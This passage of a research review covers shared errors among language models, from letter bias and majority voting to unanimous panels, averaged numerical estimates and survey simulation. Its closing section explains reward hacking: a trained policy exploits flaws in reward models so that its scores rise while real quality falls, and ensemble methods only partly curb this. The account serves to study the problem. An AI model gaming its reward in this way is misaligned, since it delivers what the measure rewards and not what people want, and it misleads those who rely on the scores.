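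After accounting for the models' overall skill, a strong cluster of questions remained, but they were grouped by the letter of the correct answer. When Ali rotated the options, moving a correct answer from B to C, for example, the cluster followed the letter, not the question. Much of the effect came from one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered A in 81% of its replies. It was right on most questions whose correct answer was A, so those questions looked like a subject it knew.

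Ali's remedy is to ask every question four times, with the correct answer at each letter once, and to count it as known only if the model is right every time. A model that guesses with a fixed preference for some letter passes on at most 1 in 256 questions on average. Only a marginal cluster remained, which Ali linked mainly to near-duplicates such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. The test could easily miss small groups of related questions, so it does not rule out shared gaps.

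Ali's result does not overturn that of Kim and colleagues, because Ali studied which questions models get wrong together and Kim and colleagues studied which wrong answer the models choose. But it raises a doubt about Kim and colleagues' chance level, which assumes that a wrong model picks among the wrong options at random. Two models that both favour option A when they guess would match more often than this chance level without sharing any belief about the answer.

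*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a baseline that accounts for letter preferences by keeping each model's own distribution of wrong letters. The test covered 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed (67%, against 31% expected). GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14 (71%, against 38% expected). GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which was not statistically significant. The sample is very small, but letter preference alone does not seem to explain the matches.

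### Voting among fifteen models

If models give the same wrong answers this often, a majority vote should improve accuracy less than expected from the number of voters. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions.

| Models | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
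| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.2 | 86–87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM 4.6, Kimi K2.5 | 75–80% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, WizardLM-2, Qwen3 235B, Nemotron 49B, Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B | 66–73% |
| Nova Lite, Command R | 58% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| At least one of the 15 is right | 98.4% |

The majority vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models but less accurate than the best one. The average model scored 74.6%, and if the models' errors were independent, a majority of 15 such models would be right on about 98% of questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the shortfall to shared misconceptions, since the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote also gives every model equal weight, so the weaker models can outvote the four best.

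A vote among the models is better than picking one at random, so it helps someone who has no labels and doesn't know which model is best. Someone with a few hundred labelled questions can find the best model and should use it instead.

Unanimous agreement was a much better sign of a correct answer than majority agreement. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so at least 95% of their unanimous answers were correct. But those answers cover only about a third of the test. Some of the questions that nearly all the models missed referred to a document missing from the prompt or to a recent court ruling, so a sixteenth model would presumably have failed on them too.

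### Unanimous panels and the errors they hide

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, makes the most favourable case for agreement. Four models, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, each solve a problem once, independently, and the panel takes the most common answer. The table shows the panel's results when all four models agreed. MATH-500 and AIME are sets of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options.

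| Benchmark | Problems | Unanimous and wrong | Accuracy when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA | 198 | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 14.3% | 70.2% |

The last column implies that the panel was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 GPQA problems. Six of those unanimous answers, nearly a quarter, were marked wrong. Two of the six were correct answers written in an unexpected form. In the other four, the models shared a convention or an assumption. In one chemistry problem, for instance, all four models gave an enthalpy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

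Liu reports no unanimous errors on 530 pooled mathematics problems. This is hard to reconcile with the rates given for each benchmark, which are 0.4% on MATH-500, 1.4% on a set of school problems and 4.0% on olympiad problems. The rate in mathematics is low but not zero. Agreement is probably more informative in mathematics than on multiple-choice questions because a wrong calculation can produce many different numbers, while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong options.

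Liu derives a formula for the chance that all M models give the same wrong answer:

s^M × the product, for j from 0 to M − 1, of [(1 − a) × k + j] / (k + j), where k = 1/ρ − 1.

Here a is the models' average accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their errors, and s is the probability that a wrong model gives the one popular wrong answer. Four models with 80% accuracy, an error correlation of 0.5 and s = 0.8 would all be wrong on 7.0% of problems and all give the same wrong answer on 2.9%. If their errors were independent, these figures would be 0.16% and 0.07%. After Liu extended the formula to allow for several popular wrong answers, it predicted the observed rates to within about one percentage point on average. Estimating its inputs for a new subject requires labelled problems, though Liu suggests a few hundred are enough.

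Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. The correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated samples of one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 between models from different families. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mixed panel beat repeated samples of equally accurate models by 12 to 17 points. The gain almost disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

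Repeated samples from a single model can largely agree on a wrong answer. Ding analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. On GPQA, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question were the same, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, so GPT-4.1's greater consistency was a poor reason to prefer it.

### Averaging and debate in numerical estimates

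When a question asks for a number, models' errors could cancel even if no single answer is right. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this with Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They used 15 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Mistral 7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

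Averaging the estimates of thirty copies of one model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. Without the bias that the copies shared on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.906, so by the earlier formula for correlated ensembles, thirty copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones. For draws from different models, the correlation was 0.59, which makes thirty draws equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. Mixtures of different models did better than teams of copies of their member models, but no mixture did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model.

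Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies read one another's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within a team shrank by 93%, while the error the copies shared on each question barely changed. The near-perfect agreement among the final answers was therefore no evidence of accuracy, so agreement is worth measuring before the models communicate.

### Shared errors that cancel in a comparison

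Errors that models share do less harm when the user wants the difference between two estimates. Some researchers ask language models to answer surveys as if they were people from a given country. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested whether disagreement among six models used this way (Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small, Mistral Large, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Next 80B) reveals which results are wrong. The test used 60 survey questions in 12 countries for which human answers exist, and counted an estimate as invalid if it was clearly more than ten percentage points off.

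Disagreement separated invalid from valid estimates of a single country's answers with an AUROC of 0.71. For differences between two countries, the AUROC was 0.87, and 0.86 on 24 held-out questions. Zerhoudi attributes 58% of the variance in the six simulators' errors to errors they all share, and found that about two thirds of this shared part is the same in every country.

Suppose all six simulators overstate support for a policy by 15 points in both Germany and Japan. Both countries' figures are then wrong, and disagreement cannot detect the error because the simulators agree. The difference between the countries is still right, since the error cancels. Zerhoudi confirmed this explanation by estimating the constant error from human answers in seven countries and subtracting it in the other five. This reduced the average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points and left disagreement unchanged.

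The practical gain was modest. Sending the fifth of contrasts on which the simulators disagreed most to human respondents lowered the share of invalid results among the rest from 63.7% to 54.8%, excluding contrasts that the data could not settle. Agreement among the simulators was therefore not enough reason to trust a result.

### Reward models under optimisation

Training a language model against a reward model creates distribution shift. Developers train the reward model on human choices between pairs of responses, so that it gives higher scores to responses people would prefer. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, to produce responses with high scores. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the reward model learned from. Beyond some point, the score keeps rising while real quality falls, because the policy produces responses that the reward model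 overrates. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

An ensemble of reward models offers a possible defence. If the models were trained on the same preferences but extrapolate differently, they should disagree about strange responses, and the developer can make disagreement costly. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, R_k:

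- the mean of the scores
- the lowest score (worst-case optimisation)
- the mean − λ × the variance of the scores (uncertainty-weighted optimisation), where λ sets the price of disagreement

Suppose five reward models give an ordinary response the scores 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.1 and 1.9, and a strange one 5, 1, 1.5, 1 and 4. The strange response has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2.0. But subtracting λ = 0.5 times the variance from each mean leaves the strange response with 1.1 and the ordinary one with 1.99. The strange response also has the lower minimum score, 1 against 1.8. The ordinary response therefore ranks first under both the variance penalty and the minimum-score rule. If a third response exploits a flaw that all five models share, and each gives it a 5, the variance is zero and that response ranks first under every rule.

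Because human judgement is expensive, Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses, then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels. In one version they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate how often people disagree.

They first optimised by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the mean did when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, final quality as scored by the large model was about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

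Reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself, was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which clearly reduced quality. The results are encouraging, but the large model was the measure of success, so any flaw it shares with the small models would have counted as good performance.

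The five models in each ensemble also started from the same pretrained language model, and differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and the order of their training examples. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared such ensembles with ones whose members came from separate pretraining runs. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds beat a single reward model. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, and the researchers describe several forms that persisted because all the members made similar errors.

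Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaces three separate reward models with one shared network with three final layers. This did about as well as the full ensemble and needed one pass through the training data instead of three. But its members share every feature below the last layer, so their disagreement is even less likely to reveal a flaw in those features.

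*UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model that combines several specialised parts, surveys other variants. One earlier comparison found that ensembles that train small added sets of weights throughout the network (LoRA) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that vary only the last layer. Another method averages the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions. The averaged model scores unfamiliar responses more reliably and takes only as much compute to run as one model, but it provides no disagreement to penalise.
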